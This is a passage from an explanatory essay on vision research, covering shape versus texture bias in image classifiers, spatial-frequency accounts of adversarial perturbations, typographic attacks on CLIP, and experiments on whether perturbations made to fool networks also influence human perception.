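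A program makes such a picture by keeping the large-scale layout of one photograph and matching the small-scale patterns of another. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They used only photographs that all four of their networks had labelled correctly, so each network could recognise both source photographs separately. Ten people saw each combined picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

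They then calculated the shape bias, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

If a network assigns 150 pictures to the shape's class, 450 to the texture's class and 600 to other classes, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25 per cent. The calculation leaves out the 600 pictures assigned to other classes.

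| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The brushwork is unrelated to the class, so a network trained on these pictures has to learn other features. The network's design stayed the same, so the preference for texture came from the training photographs, not the design.

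They also showed why ordinary photographs encourage this preference. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. On the repainted pictures, it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Tiny patches of ordinary photographs therefore predict the class well, even though people don't rely on them.

The texture results support part of what Ilyas and colleagues concluded from perturbations, that networks learn whatever features predict the label, whether or not people use them. They don't explain why faint perturbations work, because elephant skin is plainly visible and painting it onto a cat changes the pixels by far more than 8 steps out of 255. A network that made no use of texture could still be misled by faint patterns.

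### Taking one cue away

When shape and texture conflict, the one that determines the answer may simply be more conspicuous. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the elephant-skin test pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is much more of it, and it also carries colour and bits of outline. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

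*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the point about the background by removing texture from everything except the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it on the original test. The networks were unchanged, so the score depends heavily on how much of the picture the texture fills.

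Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

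| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling preserves texture, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have lost little accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training substantially reduces this dependence.

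The columns can't be compared directly, though. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a network would tend to lose more from the shuffle even if it relied on shape and texture equally. Shuffling also creates seams that ordinary photographs don't contain, and some modern training methods already alter pictures in similar ways, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

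Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object as textures, such as a wall of bottles. Each small bottle is part of the texture by their definition, but Burgert and colleagues would class it as a local shape. Both experiments support the narrower claim that ordinarily trained networks depend more than people do on patterns a few dozen pixels across. That fits Springer and colleagues' idea that perturbations contain small parts of an animal, such as whiskers, but neither experiment tested parts as faint as a perturbation.

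The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on medical images, it relied more on colour. When they trained it on aerial and satellite images, where many classes are things like fields and housing, it relied more on texture.

### A ratio that hides its ingredients

Shape bias has a further weakness because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when convolutional networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they gave the shape's class on 4 per cent of the elephant-skin pictures and the texture's class on 21 per cent. When the researchers restricted the allowed answers, the figures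 were 20 and 30 per cent. Going by these averages, shortening the list of answers alone raises the shape bias from 16 to 40 per cent.

The pictures were hard for people too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures. Each shows either a clear shape with little texture or a clear texture with little shape, and people agreed about them much more (0.98 and 0.80). The network is scored on where it ranks the correct class among all 1,000 classes. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and the average over many pictures of one kind is the network's sensitivity to shape or to texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 preferred neither on this test,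 with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test.

The two tests also give different results for adversarial training. On the elephant-skin pictures, 12 adversarially trained networks moved strongly towards shape, more than networks whose training was meant to teach shape. On Kim and colleagues' pictures, their preference did not change significantly, and they did not become more sensitive to either cue. The results may differ because adversarial training makes a network worse at recognising textures, which raises the ratio without any gain on shapes.

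I would not treat the new test as the final word, however.

Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to favour neither cue, and they counted the result as evidence that their test works. Their pictures show one cue at a time, so the test measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, not which cue it relies on when both are present. The dog-like pictures that emerge from an adversarially trained network's gradients also don't show that it relies more on outlines than on fur.

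### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models score higher than older classifiers on the elephant-skin test. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the models each picture and asked them to choose from the 16 categories. In the last column, an answer is correct if it matches either the shape or the texture.

| Model | Shape bias | Shape or texture named |
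|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.75% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.58% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.50% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.33% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.33% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.25% |

GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Gavrikov and colleagues moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Human shape bias also depends on instructions, falling from 96 to about 70 per cent when Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape. A single score therefore describes only a model's answers to one question, and the model may have information about both shape and texture.

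A model with a high shape bias may still fail to recognise a shape in a different kind of picture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested models on scenes whose parts together form a hidden object that people spot easily. GPT-4o named the object in 15 per cent of the scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 12 per cent, although they had been prompted to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, which does very well on the elephant-skin test, recognised the object in only 14 per cent.

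Lu, Thorat and colleagues' own network reached 36 per cent. They trained it on pictures that start out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually sharpen, as a child's vision does between birth and adulthood. Versions of this training raised the shape bias from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. Under the strongest PGD attack in the comparison, a network trained this way was also right more often than an ordinary one, 39 per cent of the time compared with 11 per cent.

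The network's robustness and its preference for shape may be separate results of the same training. To imitate a baby's poor contrast vision, the program deletes the weakest components of each picture. The network may therefore resist attacks because it learned less from the faint patterns that small perturbations exploit. Deleting these components contributed most to robustness, and on its own it raised the shape bias to 0.73, while blurring alone raised it only to 0.41.

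### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A sky that fades slowly from light to dark has a low frequency, and the weave of a shirt has a high one. Take a row of eight pixels:

0.72, 0.68, 0.72, 0.68, 0.32, 0.28, 0.32, 0.28

The coarse part is a bright left half at 0.70 and a dark right half at 0.30. The fine part adds and subtracts 0.02 at alternate pixels. Averaging each pair of neighbours, which is roughly what blurring does, removes the fine part and leaves the coarse part.

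Suppose one classifier adds up the odd-numbered pixels, subtracts the even-numbered ones and gets a score of 0.16. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.04, about ten steps out of 255, can reverse the alternation and turn the score into −0.16. A second classifier subtracts the right half from the left and gets 1.6. Changes of the same size can only lower this score to 1.28, which is still positive, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

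The second classifier is safe because its pattern is strong, not because it is coarse. If the left half were 0.52 and the right half 0.48, the score would also be 0.16, and an attacker could reverse it with a perturbation as smooth as the pattern, darkening the whole left half by 0.04 and brightening the whole right half by the same amount.

For whole pictures, a Fourier transform writes the image *x* as a sum of waves. A program keeps the waves below a chosen frequency as the coarse part $x_l$ and the rest as the fine part $x_h$, so that

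$$x=x_l+x_h$$

*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) split photographs into coarse and fine parts and found that networks use the fine part. In some cases, a network correctly labels the fine part alone, although a person can barely make anything out in it. No attack altered these pictures, so the result independently supports the claim that photographs contain predictive patterns that people miss. However, these selected cases do not show how often a network depends on such patterns when the coarse part is also present.

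Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another. Of the answers that matched either photograph, 34.5 per cent of InternVL-Chat 1.1's and 52.4 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's matched the one that supplied the coarse part. Two models of the same period can therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on fine detail.

The common description of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise fails as a general account. Many do look like fine speckle, and fine patterns in photographs tend to be weak, so a small change can reverse them. But random noise that varies from pixel to pixel also contains plenty of high frequencies, and in Szegedy and colleagues' tests it was far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames had smooth colours and still misled the networks.

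In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient. These frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. Since gradient attacks follow the input gradient, the frequencies in their perturbations should vary in the same way.

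According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), training on noisy or attacked images made networks better at handling high-frequency corruptions, such as noise, but worse at low-frequency ones, such as fog. A defence that only removed fine detail would therefore leave other weaknesses.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

Some misleading changes need no calculation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user supplies a caption for each possible class, and the best-matching caption determines the label.

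Other words and symbols had similar effects. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that CLIP labeled a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture, and a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were scattered over the image. OpenAI, which built CLIP, linked these mistakes to units inside the network that respond both to a thing and to symbols for it.

The note is an adversarial example in the broad sense, since someone added it to cause a wrong answer. It differs from a faint perturbation because people can see and read it. Written names are useful evidence in ordinary pictures, where the word on a shop front or packet often identifies what is there. The test shows that CLIP uses writing, but it doesn't explain why invisible changes cause errors.

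The mistake also depends on which captions CLIP can choose from. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" contains both an apple and a word, so a caption that names only one object doesn't describe it well. Better-worded captions reduce the errors considerably, which suggests that CLIP's representation of the picture still includes the apple. Brown and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their adversarial patch, which appeared alongside a real object in an image that could receive only one label.

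Written words still strongly influence newer models. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) borrowed the Stroop test from psychology, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green. CLIP, the similar model SigLIP-2, and models that answer in words, including LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, overwhelmingly followed the word. People also lean towards the word. In more realistic pictures, CLIP followed the word on signs full of text and the colour on icons or strongly coloured areas. The test sets words against colours, not objects, so it doesn't measure how often these models would still mistake a labelled apple for an iPod.

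## Testing people on the same images

Most work on adversarial examples assumes that the changes that mislead a network do not mislead people. Some teams have tested this by showing people images made to mislead networks and recording their answers. In the observer study of eyeglass frames, people judged only whether a design looked real, so the study did not test this assumption.

Such experiments could support three conclusions: that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, that those patterns fool people to the same degree, or that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. The first can be true without the other two. For example, a smoke alarm and a cook both respond to burning toast, but they may need different amounts of smoke, and only the cook recognises the toast.

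### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave people so little time that even a weak influence might show up as errors. Each of 38 people saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten noise patterns for 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

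The team couldn't compute an input gradient for a human brain, so they relied on perturbations made for neural networks also working on people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. The L-infinity limit let each pixel value change by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the common limit of 8. People could see the change, but with unlimited time they generally still named the right animal or vegetable.

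The main control was the same perturbation flipped upside down, which kept its size but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of the answers.

People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report fuller statistics for the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbations in 61 of the 91 combinations of a person and a pair of classes, compared with about half expected by chance.

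A perturbation that lines up with a cat may cause more mistakes just by hiding the cat's ears, without making it look like a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed 50 people the cat and dog pictures with no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5 per cent with the upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent with the flipped ones. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

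Hidden detail cannot easily explain another of Elsayed and colleagues' results. They took pictures of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed them towards "cat" or "dog" with a budget of 40, and made people choose between cat and dog. Both answers were wrong, so hiding parts of the airplane should have left the choice at 50 per cent. For all three pairs of classes, people picked the attack's target class significantly more often than that. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, and it appeared in quicker answers but not in the slowest ones.

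### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) left each picture on the screen until the participant answered. They told participants that a machine had labeled the pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In one of the eight experiments, they instead asked "What is this?" Each experiment had about 200 online participants, except the one with solid objects, which had about 400.

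The table gives two measures of the same data. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often the average person matched it.

| Pictures and options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated patterns, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
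| Generated patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Generated patterns, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same, asked "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 pictures to match to a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, 2 labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
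| Computer images of solid objects, 2 labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last column greatly overstates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of people guessing at random would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

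Agreement was still well above chance, but the first five rows do not involve altered photographs. Another team generated those patterns from scratch, adjusting them until a network confidently labelled them as objects. One is a round golden blob labelled "bagel", which a person could guess from the colour and shape. The last three rows are closer to the attacks on photographs and objects. The solid objects came from Athalye and colleagues, who also made the turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the faintly perturbed panda.

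### Changing the options and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to find out what the agreement depended on. One of the generated patterns contains a bright orange curve, and the network called it a "volcano". If the alternatives are three random labels, "volcano" may be the only option that fits the curve. They instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also fit the curve.

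They used ten such pictures and two groups of 100 people. Average agreement was 49.8 per cent with random alternatives and 28.5 per cent with the chosen ones, where chance was 25 per cent. People could tell from the pattern roughly what kind of object would fit, but the network had more than 99 per cent confidence in its label, even though all these alternatives were among its 1,000 classes.

The choice of picture mattered just as much. For each of the ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues had five patterns that the network labelled with equal confidence. They asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the class and which looked least like it, then tested one new group on the best likenesses and another on the worst. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best likenesses and below chance for the worst. The low score was almost certain because people had already picked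 those pictures as poor likenesses, but the experiment also showed that the network's confidence didn't distinguish good likenesses from bad ones.

In another experiment, people chose from ten options for each picture. They agreed with the network 26 per cent of the time on patterns made for ImageNet networks, but hardly more than chance on patterns made for digit classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static-like pictures for two ImageNet networks and asked people which of three pictures matched a label. People did no better than chance overall, and did not reliably beat chance on any single picture.

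The last experiment used 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If networks and people used similar patterns, people should have found it easier to guess the labels of pictures that misled so many networks. But when the alternatives were carefully chosen, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

Picking alternatives by eye to match a picture's visible features is a little like attacking the participants, because it favors the options most likely to draw them away from the label. This is a fair test of whether a picture identifies one class, but too strict a test of whether it contains any visible evidence for the label. The results with random alternatives suggest that many of these pictures do contain some.

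### Two copies of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller perturbations affected people's choices when there was no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. Both copies clearly showed the same object, so people could not use it to choose between them. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

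In the strictest of these experiments, people saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50 per cent.

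| The two copies | Participants | Choices in the network's direction, above the 50% chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

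The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets, and "cat" stands for several classes. The effect grew with the budget but was already present at 2 steps. At that budget, 52 per cent of people's choices in the strictest experiment were for the copy that the attack favoured, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that the team had not used to compute the perturbations.

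An effect of two percentage points is too small to detect in any one person. Each participant made 96 choices, or 24 at each budget if the team divided them equally, so 52 per cent means about half a choice more than guessing would give. But the 389 participants together made about 9,300 choices at each budget, and chance would rarely move the average by more than one point.

How much a picture influenced people was also only weakly correlated with how much it influenced an unfamiliar network. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 in the three experiments. People may respond to only a few of the patterns in a perturbation.

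A further experiment hints at which patterns those are. When 396 people compared attacks on vision transformers with attacks on convolutional networks, they more often chose the transformer's picture as looking more like the target. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines already in the photograph. People tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, though this correlation was also weak, at 0.16.

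### Perturbations from robust networks

The input gradients of adversarially trained networks show recognisable parts of objects, so perturbations computed from these gradients might influence people more than those from ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) with 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons for classes such as dog, frog and crab. Someone guessing at random would pick any given class about 11 per cent of the time.

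The perturbations had an L2 size of up to 30, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 30 changes each colour value by about 20 brightness steps. This size is ten times the maximum used to train the most effective robust network, but much less than the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

At size 30, untargeted perturbations from this network stopped people from naming the original class about 90 per cent of the time, and targeted ones made people choose the intended class 60 per cent of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had no targeted effect and rarely stopped people from recognising the original class. Blending the picture with a real photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, did not work either, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

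Viewing time mattered much less here than Elsayed and colleagues' results might suggest. In follow-up tests, varying it from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people failed to identify the original class. The starting picture did not matter much either, with targeted perturbations succeeding 55 per cent of the time on assorted pictures from the internet and 70 per cent on random noise.

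But if most people call an altered picture of a dog a cat, it is hard to say that they are wrong, because the perturbation may have added a faint cat. Bartoldson and colleagues had the same difficulty with the altered picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse. Elsayed and colleagues could judge errors against what people saw with unlimited time, but Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations still worked at the longer viewing times they tried. The Gaziv experiment is therefore strong evidence that robust networks and people use some of the same patterns, but much weaker evidence that people can be fooled.

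Even then, the match was inexact, because a perturbation had to be about twice as large to make people miss the original class as often as a second robust network did.

Brain recordings suggest something similar. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that robust networks respond to small targeted changes in a brain-like way, while standard networks do not. These results concern brain activity, however, which can change without changing what a person would call the picture.

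People also differ from one another, which averages such as 60 per cent don't show. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made pictures near a network's boundary between two classes, such as frog and turtle, and found that people disagreed about them. Further training on people's answers made networks about 4 per cent more accurate at predicting a group's choices, and training on one person's answers improved accuracy by about 2 per cent. The researchers then used the networks to design pictures to steer particular people's answers.

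### Pictures that match only for the network

An attack makes a small change that alters the network's answer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looking for large changes that leave the network's response the same. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to a person as pure yellow light.

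The previous section's second classifier, which subtracts the right half of a row of pixels from the left half, has metamers that are easy to find. It gave a score of 1.6 to a row with a bright left half, a dark right half and faint stripes. It gives exactly the same score to this row, which has stripes 15 times as strong:

1.0, 0.4, 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.0, 0.6, 0.0

Feather and colleagues made pictures much as Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt theirs, but started from random noise. They matched a deep network's response to a photograph at various layers, not just the second-to-last. Every layer after the matched one responds almost identically to the two pictures, and the network gives both the same label. Feather and colleagues showed the pictures to groups of about 20 people, followed each one with a noise mask, and asked people to choose among 16 categories, so random guessing would be right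 6.25 per cent of the time.

People could recognise pictures matched to photographs at the networks' early layers, which still looked much like the originals. In all ten ordinary image networks, recognition fell at later layers and was near chance at the last ones. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on stylised pictures to rely less on texture.

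Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random noise of the same size did not. Robustness itself does not seem to be the reason, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version designed to avoid false patterns when it shrinks an image had much more recognisable metamers than the version whose first stage imitates the visual cortex.

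Even a robust network may give the same answer to pictures that people would never confuse, and an attack that makes only small changes to an image cannot reveal this.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these pictures too. Sets of metamers that were easier for other networks to recognise were also easier for people. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from a general difference between networks and people.

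People may have peculiarities too, but nobody can compute a person's metamers the way they can compute a model's, because that requires access to the brain's internal responses. *MAME* describes a way to search for them using people's judgments as feedback instead.

### Shared patterns without shared vision

The evidence indicates that people are sensitive to some of the patterns that mislead networks. The omelette experiment is the best evidence of this for faint perturbations, because people answered differently about the same two pictures when the question changed. These findings reduce the contrast that Ilyas and colleagues draw between what networks use and what people can see, because some fragile patterns do affect people, though usually too weakly to change how they label a picture.

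The evidence does not support the claim that ordinary perturbations fool people as much as they fool networks. The gap between 52 and 85.3 per cent is large, and the comparison is reasonably fair because the perturbations were not made using the tested network's own gradients. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people made few mistakes when naming single altered pictures, even at a perturbation budget of 16.

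All these experiments measure how well attacks on networks transfer to people. Even when those attacks fail, a perturbation designed for the human brain might still fool people. Ford and colleagues' argument about noise applies to any classifier that makes mistakes, including people, so small changes that would mislead a person may well exist. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with more time are more robust or whether attacks on these networks do not transfer to them.

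People and current networks do not seem to recognise objects in the same way. Feather and colleagues' pictures are direct evidence of a difference, at least for the networks they tested. High agreement between people and networks in a multiple-choice task would not show that they recognise objects alike. As Zhou and Firestone point out, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A classifier can give only one kind of answer for both cases, and so can a participant who has to pick a label from a list.

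Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why people are harder to mislead than networks: people learn from richer experience, use vision for many tasks, perceive scenes in three dimensions, and have many feedback connections in the visual cortex. Studies they cite found that related changes made networks more robust, but their own experiments did not test these explanations in people.

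The researchers attribute the sensitivity that people and networks do share to the statistics of natural images rather than to similar internal workings. Vision transformers compare distant parts of a picture in a way that has little in common with the visual cortex, yet their perturbations influenced people at least as much as those from convolutional networks, whose design is closer to the brain's.
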